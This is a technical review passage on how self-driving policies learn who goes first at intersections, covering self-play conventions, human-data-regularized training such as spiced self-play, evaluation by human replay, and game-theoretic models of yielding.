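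To test whether half a second is enough to establish a rule, the researchers could place two cars at a crossing without signs, vary which one enters first and by how much, and see whether the car on the right goes first when the lead is small. They would have to repeat this with several policies trained from different random starts. If all of them favoured the same side, the layout of the streets would be a likely reason. If the side varied from policy to policy, chance would have determined the convention, as it did in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game. The tests in Tartu used only one trained Transformer, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

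### Relying on the other driver

Two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop. Like GIGAFLOW's policy, it has no memory of which vehicle arrived first, and neither its reward nor its training map required it to stop at stop signs.

A convention learned in self-play may have contributed to these collisions and to some of the 16 dangerous stop-sign violations. In the Tartu scenarios, the policy's copies on the main road gave way more often than not. A policy trained with such partners may pull out of a side road as if CARLA's scripted cars would also give way, though they don't share the habit. But a missing penalty or poor judgment of speed could produce the same recordings. Replaying the dangerous encounters with a copy of the policy driving the other car could help separate these causes. If the copy gave way and the danger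 disappeared, the policy had probably relied on a habit that only its copies share.

The policy also got into standoffs when it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked in time, but then neither cleared the way. These standoffs happened on the open road, but as at an intersection, one car has to let the other through. The scripted car was part of the cause, since a human driver might have backed up or steered round. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies depend too much on cooperation from other vehicles.

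Standoffs are a wider problem in self-play. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which the car keeps yielding or stays deadlocked. They rewind a failed drive to an earlier moment and retry it in several styles, from cautious to aggressive. They keep an attempt only if the car reaches its goal, no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road because of the change, and the attempt succeeds again with fresh randomness. The policy then learns to imitate the attempts they keep. This resolved a substantial fraction of the timeouts with 1% of the original amount of training. Because the cars in these retries are still copies of one policy, the method teaches a car to break a deadlock but not whose turn people would think it is.

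Training with careless partners did not make the Tartu policy fully defensive either. Each car's collision penalty has a random weight between 0 and 1. Cars with a weight below 0.1 took part in 49% of collisions late in training, although only about 19% of pairs included such a car. These pairs therefore crashed about four times as often as the others, and it made little difference how careful the second driver was. Sisask and colleagues suggest that one driver has limited ability to avoid a collision without the other's cooperation.

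The policy treated pedestrians much like cars on the main road, avoiding them without reliably giving them priority. It stopped in 39% of the 64 scenarios where a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and cut in front in 15%. The researchers count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives a total of 85%. That definition is generous, because the simulated pedestrians follow a fixed path and never react, whereas a real person who sees a car approaching may stop in its path.

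The policy did much better at getting into the correct lane. It started in the wrong lane for its next turn in 128 scenarios and changed lanes in time in 127 of them, although for left turns it waited until 1 to 3 seconds before the turn. Much of the information it needed was in the map, which marks the lanes, and in the routes, which follow legal connections between them. The researchers gave the policy no comparable information about who should go first.

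### Why yielding is hard to reward

One remedy is to build the traffic code into the reward. This is fairly simple for stopping, and Wu and colleagues have done it. But a car could stop as required and still pull out in front of someone with priority.

Yielding is harder to define, and Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general method for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line. Suppose a car leaves a side road and a car on the main road slows down. The second driver may have braked to avoid a crash, or may have been about to turn anyway. Telling which requires knowing what the second car would have done if the first had waited. A simple penalty for making others brake could also punish a car that accepts an offer to go first, and a car could avoid the penalty entirely by never leaving the side road.

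Results from another kind of training also suggest that priority is one of the harder rules to teach. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) trained a driving model to follow traffic signs and tested it in 5,800 simulated drives. The model violated a sign in only 3.4% of them, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign and never reached its destination. On signs about obstacles, the share of drives that obeyed the sign and arrived rose from 3.7% to 90.8%. The largest remaining gaps were in priority and in choosing a route the signs allowed. The model did not learn through self-play, so these results show only that direct instruction helps much more with some rules than with others.

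Sisask and colleagues also suggest combining self-play with human driving data, as Cornelisse and colleagues have done. The data show when people wait at a side road and when they go, so nobody has to write a formula for yielding.

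## Self-play held close to human driving data

Recorded human driving contains the information about yielding that the Tartu cars lacked. One family of methods adds this information to self-play by penalizing the car for departing from a human anchor, a policy fitted to the recordings.

### How the penalty works

Training has two stages. Behavioural cloning first fits the anchor, *τ*, to the recordings, and the researchers then freeze it. A new policy, *π*, starts from scratch and trains by self-play to make this quantity as large as possible:

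*V*(*π*) − *λ* × average of *D*(*τ* ‖ *π*)

*V*(*π*) is the reward the policy can expect. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's choices are from the anchor's, averaged over the situations the car gets into. The number *λ* sets how much the divergence counts. In a situation *o* with possible actions *a*, the divergence is

*D*(*τ* ‖ *π*) = Σ *τ*(*a* | *o*) log [*τ*(*a* | *o*) / *π*(*a* | *o*)]

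The divergence is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows when *π* gives little probability to an action that the anchor predicts people are likely to take. If the anchor yields 90% of the time and goes 10% of the time, a policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.37 from it, and one that yields only 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.8.

Observationally augmented self-play also adds human data to the objective, but only for recorded situations. An anchor predicts a move in every situation that comes up in self-play, though its prediction may be poor if the situation is unlike any in the recorded data.

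Suppose a car with this anchor reaches a crossing from the left just as another arrives from the right, and yielding and going bring it the same reward. In plain self-play, chance would decide which habit the car develops. With the penalty, whatever its weight, the car's best policy is to copy the anchor and yield 90% of the time.

The weight matters when going and yielding earn different rewards. The table shows how often the best policy goes in two other situations, with an anchor that goes 10% of the time in both. In the first, going saves a little time and earns 0.1 points more than yielding. In the second, going causes a crash and earns 1 point less than yielding, and the anchor goes only because it imitates people badly.

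| Weight *λ* | Going saves time | Going causes a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 11% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |

If the penalty is too weak, the car ignores the human habit to save a moment, and if it is too strong, the car copies the anchor's mistakes, including fatal ones. A range of penalties in between works because a crash is much worse than a short delay.

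The penalty can also eliminate a wrong convention. If the anchor in the two-car game has the right-hand car going 90% of the time and the left-hand car 10%, two drivers who followed it would crash in 9% of encounters. When *λ* is 1, the game has only one equilibrium, in which the right-hand car goes 96% of the time and the left-hand car 0.1%, and they crash in about one encounter in a thousand. The anchor determines which convention the drivers learn, and the reward makes them follow it more reliably than the anchor alone would. When *λ* is 0.01, "left-hand car first" is also an equilibrium, and training could end there.

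As with observationally augmented self-play, none of this helps if the recorded drivers have no clear habit.

### From a board game to driving

The method comes from research on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe but can hardly win without one another's help. In the version most researchers use, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. DORA, the program in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), learned the game purely by self-play and was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, though, its conventions differed from those of agents built from human data. A single DORA among six of those agents did no better than average, and a single one of them among six DORAs lost badly.

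*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a self-driving car at a four-way stop as an example of a machine that should follow human conventions instead of its own self-play solution. Its method applies the penalty for departing from human play when the program chooses a move, rather than during training. Without the penalty, the program played Diplomacy well but predicted human moves poorly. Pure imitation of human players gave good predictions but weak play. With an intermediate penalty, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much.

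Work on driving usually measures the divergence from the anchor to the policy, as in the formula above, whereas Jacob and colleagues measured it from the policy to the anchor, as *D*(*π* ‖ *τ*). The first form heavily penalizes ruling out anything people do. The second penalizes doing what people almost never do, but it lets a program settle on one common habit. In the example, a car that always yielded would have a divergence of only 0.1 under the second form but an infinite one under the first, because people sometimes go. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered less than having some reasonable penalty.

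Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then built the penalty into self-play itself, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They tested the result in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, who knew that each game included one program but not which player it was. Two versions of their program averaged 27% and 26% of the points, while DORA averaged 13%, slightly less than the one-seventh that an average player gets. The researchers also found that, without a continuing penalty, a program that started self-play from a policy fitted to human games drifted away from human play as training went on.

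Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the idea to driving in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. Their method, human-regularized PPO, adds the penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained the anchor on 200 recorded scenes, about 30 minutes of driving. Each car earned a point for reaching its destination and was removed from the scene if it crashed or left the road. They tried penalty weights (*λ*) from 0.001 to 0.2, and 0.06 worked best overall.

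They measured coordination with people by human replay, in which the policy drives one car and every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements. In the training scenes, plain self-play cars collided 4% of the time with copies of themselves and 24% of the time in replay. Cars trained with the penalty collided 3% and 10% of the time. The difference was largest where paths crossed. There, 40% to 65% of the plain self-play cars collided, while the collision rate of the cars trained with the penalty hardly depended on how many paths they crossed.

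However, in 10,000 new scenes, the regularized cars left the road in 9.3% of replay tests, compared with 7.0% for plain self-play. Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed this to the anchor, which had learned some bad moves from imperfect recordings. Their simulator was also slow, taking five days for 140 million steps of training.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much better anchor, a large traffic model trained on some 500,000 recorded scenes. At each step, the model gives a probability to each of 200 short movements that a road user might make next. It takes in the whole scene, whereas the policy that learns from it takes in only its own surroundings and is about 50 times smaller. The large model is used only in training, so the finished policy can simulate traffic about ten times as fast as the large model.

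On the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play, 0.716 for human-regularized PPO and 0.766 for the best imitation model. A small anchor that scored only 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732, so the anchor didn't have to be especially realistic. Realism did not improve when the researchers replaced the KL penalty with a reward based on the probability the anchor assigned to each move. They suggest that people drive in too many different ways for rewarding the likeliest moves to help.

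In their comparison, values of *λ* above 0.01 destabilised training with the simple cloned anchor, whereas the large model allowed values of up to 1 with similar results. The best value therefore depends on the anchor and the training set-up, so a figure such as 0.06 doesn't carry over from one project to another.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

In 2026 Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would be enough. They call their method spiced self-play because a small amount of data changes the whole result. The data come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. From each scene the researchers took only the path of the recording car, which a trained driver was steering by hand, because the paths of the surrounding vehicles are noisier. Two hundred scenes add up to 30 minutes of driving, while the full set of 500,000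 would add up to 52 days.

The recordings contain positions but not the actions the anchor has to learn, so the researchers calculated the forward, sideways and rotational movement that would have taken the car to its next recorded position for each tenth of a second. They then trained the anchor to predict these movements from what the simulated car could observe.

The 30-minute anchor drove badly on its own. When it controlled one car among replayed ones, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes.

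For the second stage, the researchers used PufferDrive, a simulator that runs about 390,000 steps a second on one consumer graphics card. Each simulated scene has up to 32 road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, and the policy controls all of them. Each one starts where a recorded road user started and has to reach the place where that road user ended up. An agent gains 1 point for arriving and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward has none of GIGAFLOW's many terms for comfort, lanes and red lights. The weight *λ* was 0.075. Training covered 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours.

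The table gives results for 10,000 scenes that the policies had not trained on. SMART is an imitation model that learned from the full dataset, with some further training in simulation. A collision is "at fault" if the tested car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the car arrived without colliding or leaving the road.

| Policy | Human driving data | Collisions with own copies | At-fault collisions in replay | All collisions in replay | Left the road in replay | Clean arrivals in replay |
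|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Spiced | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, the at-fault collision rate fell to a third of that for plain self-play and less than half of that for SMART. More data barely changed the rate. This would be expected if the car learns to drive from the reward and uses the recordings mainly to settle on one way of driving, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game. SMART, which learned only from recordings, had an at-fault collision rate of 12.5% when trained on only 30 minutes of them.

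The overall gain is smaller than the gain in the at-fault figures. Spiced cars left the road more than twice as often as plain self-play cars, as in the 2024 study, so the share of clean arrivals was practically the same with 30 minutes of data as with none.

The remaining collisions were less severe, however. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the sudden change in the car's speed in each at-fault collision, which is a good predictor of injury. The average change fell only from 2.1 metres per second with plain self-play to 1.8 with the spiced policy, but the largest fell from 14.8 to 7.4. Serious injuries become much more likely when the change exceeds 15 miles per hour, which happened in 23% of the collisions with plain self-play and 2% with the spiced policy. In 10,000 scenes, plain self-play would have dozens of such crashes and the spiced policy about one.

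The spiced cars also took longer to reach their destination, averaging 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for the plain self-play cars. The plain self-play cars were on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver, and 2.4 metres to one side. The penalty cut these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The score on the realism benchmark rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and didn't improve with more.

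The evidence about intersections is much weaker. The researchers watched videos and concluded that spiced cars keep larger gaps, cut in less and yield at intersections more than plain self-play cars do. In one published example, the plain policy weaves between other vehicles, while the spiced one waits for them to pass. The researchers don't report how often either policy yielded, or whether it yielded to the driver who should have gone first.

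### The 200 hardest scenes

Most recorded scenes need little coordination. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's 200 training scenes, 73% of vehicles reached their destination without crossing anyone's path. An average over random scenes is therefore a poor measure of right-of-way behavior, so the 2026 study includes a harder test on the 200 scenes, out of the 10,000, in which the recording car's path crossed the most paths of other road users. These scenes include merges, unprotected turns and busy intersections.

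In these scenes, spiced policies with at least 30 minutes of data had an at-fault collision rate of 2.1% to 2.8% in replay, compared with 4.9% for plain self-play and 2.7% for SMART. The advantage over plain self-play shrank from a factor of three to about two, and the advantage over SMART in at-fault collisions disappeared, so these figures don't support Cornelisse and colleagues' claim that their policies keep the same margins over both rivals. SMART still reached its destination cleanly far less often.

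Some of these crashes were unavoidable because a replayed vehicle cut into the tested car's lane at the last moment. The researchers also suspect that their training scenes are too short and uneventful to give the policy enough practice at close encounters. Their suggested remedies include repeating the scenes the policy handles poorly, blinding some of the cars during training, and occasionally letting the anchor drive the other vehicles.

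They repeated the 200 scenes with IDM cars, which two of GIGAFLOW's benchmarks also use. Plain self-play had an at-fault rate of 3.8%, compared with 2.8%, 3.6% and 2.2% for the spiced policies with 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of data. These differences are small, and two of the three spiced policies had slightly fewer clean arrivals than plain self-play. Because IDM cars brake for anything in their path, the test can't show whether the spiced policies had learned to drive more courteously.

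### What human replay leaves out

Replayed drivers repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the tested car. Suppose the tested car replaces a driver who let a car on the right go first at a four-way stop. If the tested car goes first instead, the car on the right still sets off at the recorded moment and the two may collide, so replay can catch a car that takes someone else's turn. If the tested car waits long after the other has gone, the only effect in replay is that it arrives late. On a real road, the drivers behind it and across from it would begin to take its turns. The Google car of 2009 would have had an excellent collision record in such a test but would not have reached its destination.

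Replay is also unsuited to testing how a car creeps forward to claim its turn. A human driver who sees a car do this may stop, speed up or wave, but a recorded driver can't react. The tested car may learn what the other driver intends, but it can't change those intentions, so the two can't negotiate.

The definition of an at-fault collision also misses some of the tested car's errors. It rightly excuses the car when a replayed vehicle hits it from behind. But it also excuses the car when it pulls out across traffic and is hit in the side, a likely result of misjudging whose turn it is, because the other vehicle is then not in front of it. Subtracting the at-fault collisions from the total in the table leaves excused collisions in 0.6% of scenes for plain self-play and 1.3% for the policy with 30 minutes of data. The increase may only mean that replayed vehicles, which can't brake for the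 tested car, hit a slower car from behind more often, but the published figures don't separate rear-end collisions from side collisions.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained cars directly against replayed traffic. The cars adapted to the test by becoming very good at avoiding traffic that never reacts. Their at-fault collisions in replay fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%, better than any spiced policy, but they collided with their own copies in 0.8% to 1.2% of cases.

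Realism scores have different weaknesses. SMART scored 0.755 for realism, higher than any spiced policy, although it had more than twice the at-fault collision rate. In their work on SPACeR, Chang and colleagues found scenes in which the score penalised sensible driving. In one, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, and a simulated car that safely drove straight on scored poorly. In another, sensor noise made two recorded cars appear to collide, so the benchmark favoured simulated cars that also collided.

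The researchers propose testing cars among SPACeR agents, which react, instead of in replay. The 38 driving programs they tested ranked differently among these agents than in replay, and the difference was larger than when the best imitation model controlled the traffic. They take this as a sign that their traffic is more reactive and penalizes unsafe driving more realistically. But a disagreement between two tests doesn't show which one is right, and they didn't compare either ranking with how the programs perform among people.

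Cornelisse and Vinitsky wrote in 2024 that only real driving can establish whether a policy is compatible with people, and suggested tests in virtual reality as an intermediate step. The 2026 study reports neither kind of test and lists transfer to the road as an open question.

### Haste or a rival convention?

Cornelisse and colleagues describe the faults of plain self-play as conventions that work among copies of the policy but are incompatible with people. Much of their evidence would also fit a simpler explanation, that the plain policy drives too hastily.

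The reward encourages haste because it loses 1% of its value for each tenth of a second of delay. Waiting two seconds for another car therefore reduces the value of arriving by 18%. The researchers acknowledge this side effect, noting that people want to arrive on time rather than as early as possible. The anchor partly corrects it because it was trained on data from drivers who were not rushing.

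The cars in these scenes rarely have to choose which side of the road to drive on, the standard example of a choice between rival conventions, because they start in lanes where real drivers were and head for places that real drivers reached, usually a few seconds away. Those starting points and destinations come from up to 50,000 recorded scenes and are not part of the "30 minutes" of human data.

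Adding 30 minutes of human data reduced collisions among copies by 0.8 percentage points, from 1.0% to 0.2%, and all collisions in replay by 0.7, from 2.7% to 2.0%. If plain self-play had learned a convention that worked but differed from the human one, its copies would rarely have collided with each other, and the anchor would have helped only with people. The two tests count different sets of vehicles and the margins of error are wide, but the results suggest that the anchor made the cars drive more carefully around everyone.

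A separate benchmark also supports the idea of a mismatch. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested driving programs in 1,000 difficult scenes with eight kinds of traffic. A policy trained by plain self-play with a similarly simple reward scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars driven by a policy of the same kind, 46.7 among IDM cars and 38.8 among replayed human drivers. Replay was hard for most programs, including rule-based ones that had never trained with a partner. SMART was the exception, scoring higher among replayed drivers than in any other traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners.

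This isn't conclusive either, because a policy can overfit to its partners' pace as well as to their order of priority. The self-play policy did much better among cars set to drive aggressively (58.4) than among cautious ones (44.3), which would make sense if it had overfit to partners that hurry.

Self-play doesn't always produce hasty policies. The policy that Wei and colleagues set out to repair was trained with rewards for safety, comfort and a target speed, and it failed mostly by waiting too long. Training a plain self-play policy with a reward that gives no advantage to early arrival could separate the two explanations. If its collisions in replay fell to the level of the spiced policy, haste would have been the main problem. Cross-play between separately trained plain policies would also help. The 2026 study includes neither comparison, and the GIGAFLOW paper also lacks cross-play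 of this kind.

### What the anchor can know about taking turns

Even a perfect test could reveal only habits that the anchor was able to learn. The observations listed for these cars include lanes, lane markings, road edges and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but no traffic lights or stop signs. The cars can learn to wait when cross traffic is moving, but they have no direct way to tell a four-way stop from a crossing where they have priority.

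Like GIGAFLOW's policy, the anchor has no memory, so it can't determine which of several waiting cars stopped first. Two scenes with identical inputs may call for opposite moves, and the anchor will then predict a mixture of the two. The self-play policy does have a memory and could in principle track the order of arrival. But where the anchor predicts a mixture, the penalty doesn't favor the human order over any other.

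The data also contain few examples. If 27% of the recording cars crossed another vehicle's path, as in the 2024 sample, then 30 minutes of data contain about 54 such encounters, and traffic lights probably determined who went first in many of them. Twenty observations were enough to identify which side of the road to drive on in a simple traffic game, where every driver followed the same rule. A few dozen encounters at different kinds of junction, with no data on signs or order of arrival, are much weaker evidence about whose turn it is.

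## Yielding behaviour learned from recorded intersections

A human anchor copies how people move without modelling their reasons. Researchers can also use recordings to estimate what drivers want, such as saving time or keeping their distance. A game-theoretic model then computes how drivers with those priorities would respond to one another at a crossing. Researchers hope this approach also works for unrecorded encounters, because drivers probably keep the same priorities from one crossing to the next.

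In *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to learn yielding behaviour from recordings of two American intersections without traffic lights.

### From recordings to a driving policy

In the two-car game, each driver chooses once between going and waiting. In a differential game, each driver controls a car continuously, and everyone's movements together determine each driver's cost. Chen and colleagues give driver *i* the cost

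*J*ᵢ = *G*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ Σ *F*ᵢⱼ

*G*ᵢ covers the driver's own aims of reaching a goal, keeping a normal speed and avoiding sudden changes in acceleration or steering. *F*ᵢⱼ is a penalty for coming close to car *j*. It grows steeply when the cars are less than about 3 metres apart and is larger when they are approaching each other. The weight *w*ᵢ sets how much driver *i* minds being close to other cars, so an aggressive driver has a low weight.

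Both cars in a pair have the same *F*, which makes this a potential game. In a potential game, a single shared quantity, the potential, falls whenever any driver lowers their own cost. Here it is

Φ = Σ *G*ᵢ / *w*ᵢ + Σ *F*ᵢⱼ, with each pair of cars counted once.

If driver *i* changes plan and the others don't, only *G*ᵢ and the penalties involving car *i* change, so *J*ᵢ changes by exactly *w*ᵢ times as much as Φ. A selfish driver who lowers their own *J*ᵢ therefore also lowers Φ, which is the same function for all the drivers.

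Fictitious play is a way of finding an equilibrium through repeated replies. In the classic version, each player keeps a tally of what the others have done and chooses the best reply to that mixture. In Chen and colleagues' version, the cars keep no tally and take turns choosing the best reply to the others' current plans, much like the players in Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem. No reply can raise Φ, and Φ can't fall for ever. Chen and colleagues prove that if each car always has a single best reply, any set of plans this process settles on is a Nash equilibrium.

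The recordings come from INTERACTION, a 2019 international dataset that covers merges, roundabouts and unsignalized intersections. Chen and colleagues built each scene around a turning vehicle and added the vehicles whose paths conflicted with it, because traffic going straight would otherwise have dominated the data. This gave them 4,707 scenes with an average of just over three vehicles each, and they used 70% of the scenes for training.

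For each car, a neural network receives an image of the road edges, one second of every vehicle's movement and the car's goal. It produces the weight *w*ᵢ and a first plan for the next three seconds. The cars then take turns improving their plans. The researchers compare the resulting paths with the recorded ones and adjust the network to reduce the difference. They write that the trained network can plan without this slow alternating search, in about 68 milliseconds per vehicle.

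### How closely the plans match the recordings

The table shows the average distance in metres between planned and recorded positions at the two intersections, MA and GL. GameFormer is a larger network that models several rounds of drivers responding to each other. The energy-based model is also a potential game, but its training doesn't involve taking turns.

| Method | MA, goal given | GL, goal given | MA, no goal | GL, no goal |
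|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| GameFormer | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Energy-based potential game | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Modelling the interaction clearly helped. Behavioural cloning had errors about twice as large as the researchers' own method, and it brought two vehicles within 3 metres of each other, which they count as a collision, in 5% of scenes with goals and about 10% without. Their method had no collisions in either test. The Intelligent Driver Model also had none, but its positions were off by about 4 metres, so avoiding collisions in these tests doesn't show that a model drives like a person.

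The results in the columns with goals are less impressive than they look, because the goal largely shows which car went first. The goal is the position the car should reach after three seconds, and the main tests supply the true one. At the average speed of about 4 metres per second, a car that keeps moving covers about 12 metres in that time, while one that yields covers much less. Without the goal, the errors roughly tripled, and Chen and colleagues' method was the most accurate of the four at one intersection and third at the other.

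The model also learned little from the recordings about what drivers value in general. The four weights that all drivers share, for the goal, smoothness, speed and safety, started at 1 and ended between 0.99 and 1.02, which Chen and colleagues explain by saying they had already scaled the costs to be comparable. The individual weights *w*ᵢ mattered more. Without them, the average error at the end of the three seconds rose from 0.37 to 0.41 metres at MA and from 0.37 to 0.47 metres at GL.

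Cars with low weights tended to go faster and accelerate harder, which the researchers interpret as aggressiveness. However, the network calculates the weight from the same second of movement used to measure those speeds. A calm driver on the main road, with no reason to slow down, could receive the same low weight as an aggressive one.

Such preferences are hard to recover from recordings. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C., one of them without signals. One parameter was the weight a driver puts on avoiding a predicted conflict. Varying it a hundredfold barely changed how well the model matched the recordings, because the recorded drivers rarely came close enough for it to matter. But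 in 93 simulated conflicts with much tighter timing, the same change reduced collisions from 48% to 12%. The researchers recommend setting this weight from safety targets instead of recordings.

Treating the crossing as a game still improved the predictions. For vehicles with another vehicle nearby, the average error was 7.6 metres, compared with 8.1 for a version in which each driver assumes the others won't react and 8.0 for one in which all drivers minimise their total cost. This agrees with Sarkar and Czarnecki's finding that an equilibrium model fitted drivers in Waterloo best.

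### Why the costs don't settle who goes first

Suppose a model had every driver's costs exactly right. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) studied this case by simulating robots and people whose paths cross and whose goals and costs everyone knows. With two agents, the game had two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of passing. Whoever went first had a slightly lower cost, so neither equilibrium was better for both. With three, there were eight kinds. Six were the possible orders of passing, and in the other two everyone circled the middle, clockwise or anticlockwise.

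A model of drivers' values therefore needs a further rule to select an equilibrium. A potential cannot always provide that rule, even though it ranks every combination of plans on a single scale. The two-car game is also a potential game, though its players seek higher values instead of lower ones. Its potential is 0 if both cars wait, 2 if exactly one goes, and −99 if both go. Both equilibria have a potential of 2, so the potential cannot be used to choose between them.

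The alternating search picks one of these equilibria for reasons unrelated to traffic. If both cars initially plan to wait, the first to revise its plan goes and the other waits. If both initially plan to go, the first to revise waits and the other goes first. In both cases, the order in which the program lists the cars determines which has priority. If one car initially plans to go and the other to wait, neither changes its plan. Khakpour and colleagues likewise note that the equilibrium their solver reaches depends on its starting point as well as on the parameters.

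When drivers differ, the peaks are no longer equal, but the better one may correspond to an order that breaks local custom. Suppose waiting adds 1 to either driver's own cost *G*, and the closeness penalty is the same in either order. Suppose also that a cautious driver has a weight of 2 and an aggressive one a weight of 0.5. Chen and colleagues' potential divides each driver's own cost by that driver's weight, so it rises by 1/2 if the cautious driver waits and by 1/0.5, or 2, if the aggressive driver waits. The potential is therefore lowest when the cautious driver waits. At a German crossing without signs, that order is wrong whenever the cautious driver is on the right.

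A designer could build the custom into the payoffs. If the left-hand driver in the two-car game loses an extra 0.5 for going, the potential is 2 when the right-hand car goes first and 1.5 when the left-hand car does. The higher peak now matches the custom, but the designer had to know the custom already. Both orders are still equilibria, and a search that starts near the lower peak will stop there.

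In Chen and colleagues' method, local custom can enter mainly through the network's first plan, which training pulls towards what people did at that intersection. The potential game then removes conflicts between the cars' plans without necessarily changing who goes first. The first plan plays a similar role to the recorded moves in observationally augmented self-play, which help by starting the policy where training will lead it to the right convention. The network's inputs limit what it can learn, because the image shows road edges but no stop signs, and one second of movement isn't enough to tell which of two stationary cars arrived first.

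The researchers report position errors and collisions, but not how often the planned order of passing matched the recorded one. Khakpour and colleagues report that their model matched the recorded order for seven of eight pairs in which one driver waited for a gap, although the model had received each car's end point, which makes the task easier.

Some planners assume which car goes first. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move knowing that the other will choose the best reply. A leader in the two-car game always goes first, because that earns 2 instead of 1. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives nudging forward to claim the right of way as an example of such commitment. Peters and colleagues cite earlier work in which such leaders became undesirably aggressive. The survey lists equilibrium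 selection as an unsolved problem and suggests testing whether game-theoretic cars select equilibria realistically in unfamiliar conditions.

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) proposes a selection rule for two vehicles in a confined space. It assumes that each vehicle knows the other's destination, which is easier to arrange between two robotaxis than between a robotaxi and a human driver.

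### Estimating what the other driver will do

A car can also look for clues during the encounter. One approach estimates the other driver's social value orientation, a measure from social psychology of how much someone cares about another person's outcome relative to their own. Schwarting and colleagues brought it into driving games in 2019. As Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, explain, it takes the form of an angle φ, and the driver maximises

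cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

The table applies this to the two-car game.

| Driver | φ | Value of going first | Value of going second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 1 | 2 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 2 | 1 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Two prosocial drivers don't care who goes first, so they depend entirely on a convention to decide. Even an altruist will go if the other driver waits, because a standoff helps nobody, and even an egoist will wait if the other driver goes. So for any pairing of prosocial, altruistic and egoistic drivers, either one going first is an equilibrium. Only a competitive driver always goes, because he cares only about the difference between the two drivers' rewards, and a crash harms both equally.

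In Shapira and Azaria's single-track game, the program that did best with people gave 87% of the weight to the human's score, which corresponds to an angle of just over 80°.

To see how an estimate changes during an encounter, suppose a self-driving car starts with a 70% belief that the other driver will yield. Every half second it checks whether the other car is creeping forward. Assume that drivers who are about to yield creep in 20% of checks, perhaps to see better, and that drivers who are about to go creep in 60%. These numbers are invented. If the other car creeps, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

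0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 44%

A second creep lowers the belief to 21%, and the self-driving car should let the other car go. If the other car had stood still at the first check, the belief would have risen to 82%. With the payoffs of the two-car game, going is worthwhile only when the belief is above about 98%. Reaching that level takes five stationary checks in a row, or two and a half seconds. This calculation treats each check as independent evidence, but a car that is creeping now will probably still be creeping half a second later, so the belief should change more slowly.

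The same calculation can compare types of driver instead of intentions, but it may then attribute behaviour to a driver's character when the driver is following a convention. Where the right-hand car goes first, a driver on the right who creeps forward is only taking their turn. A program that can adjust only φ will classify this driver as selfish, and may then predict that the driver will also push in when coming from the left.

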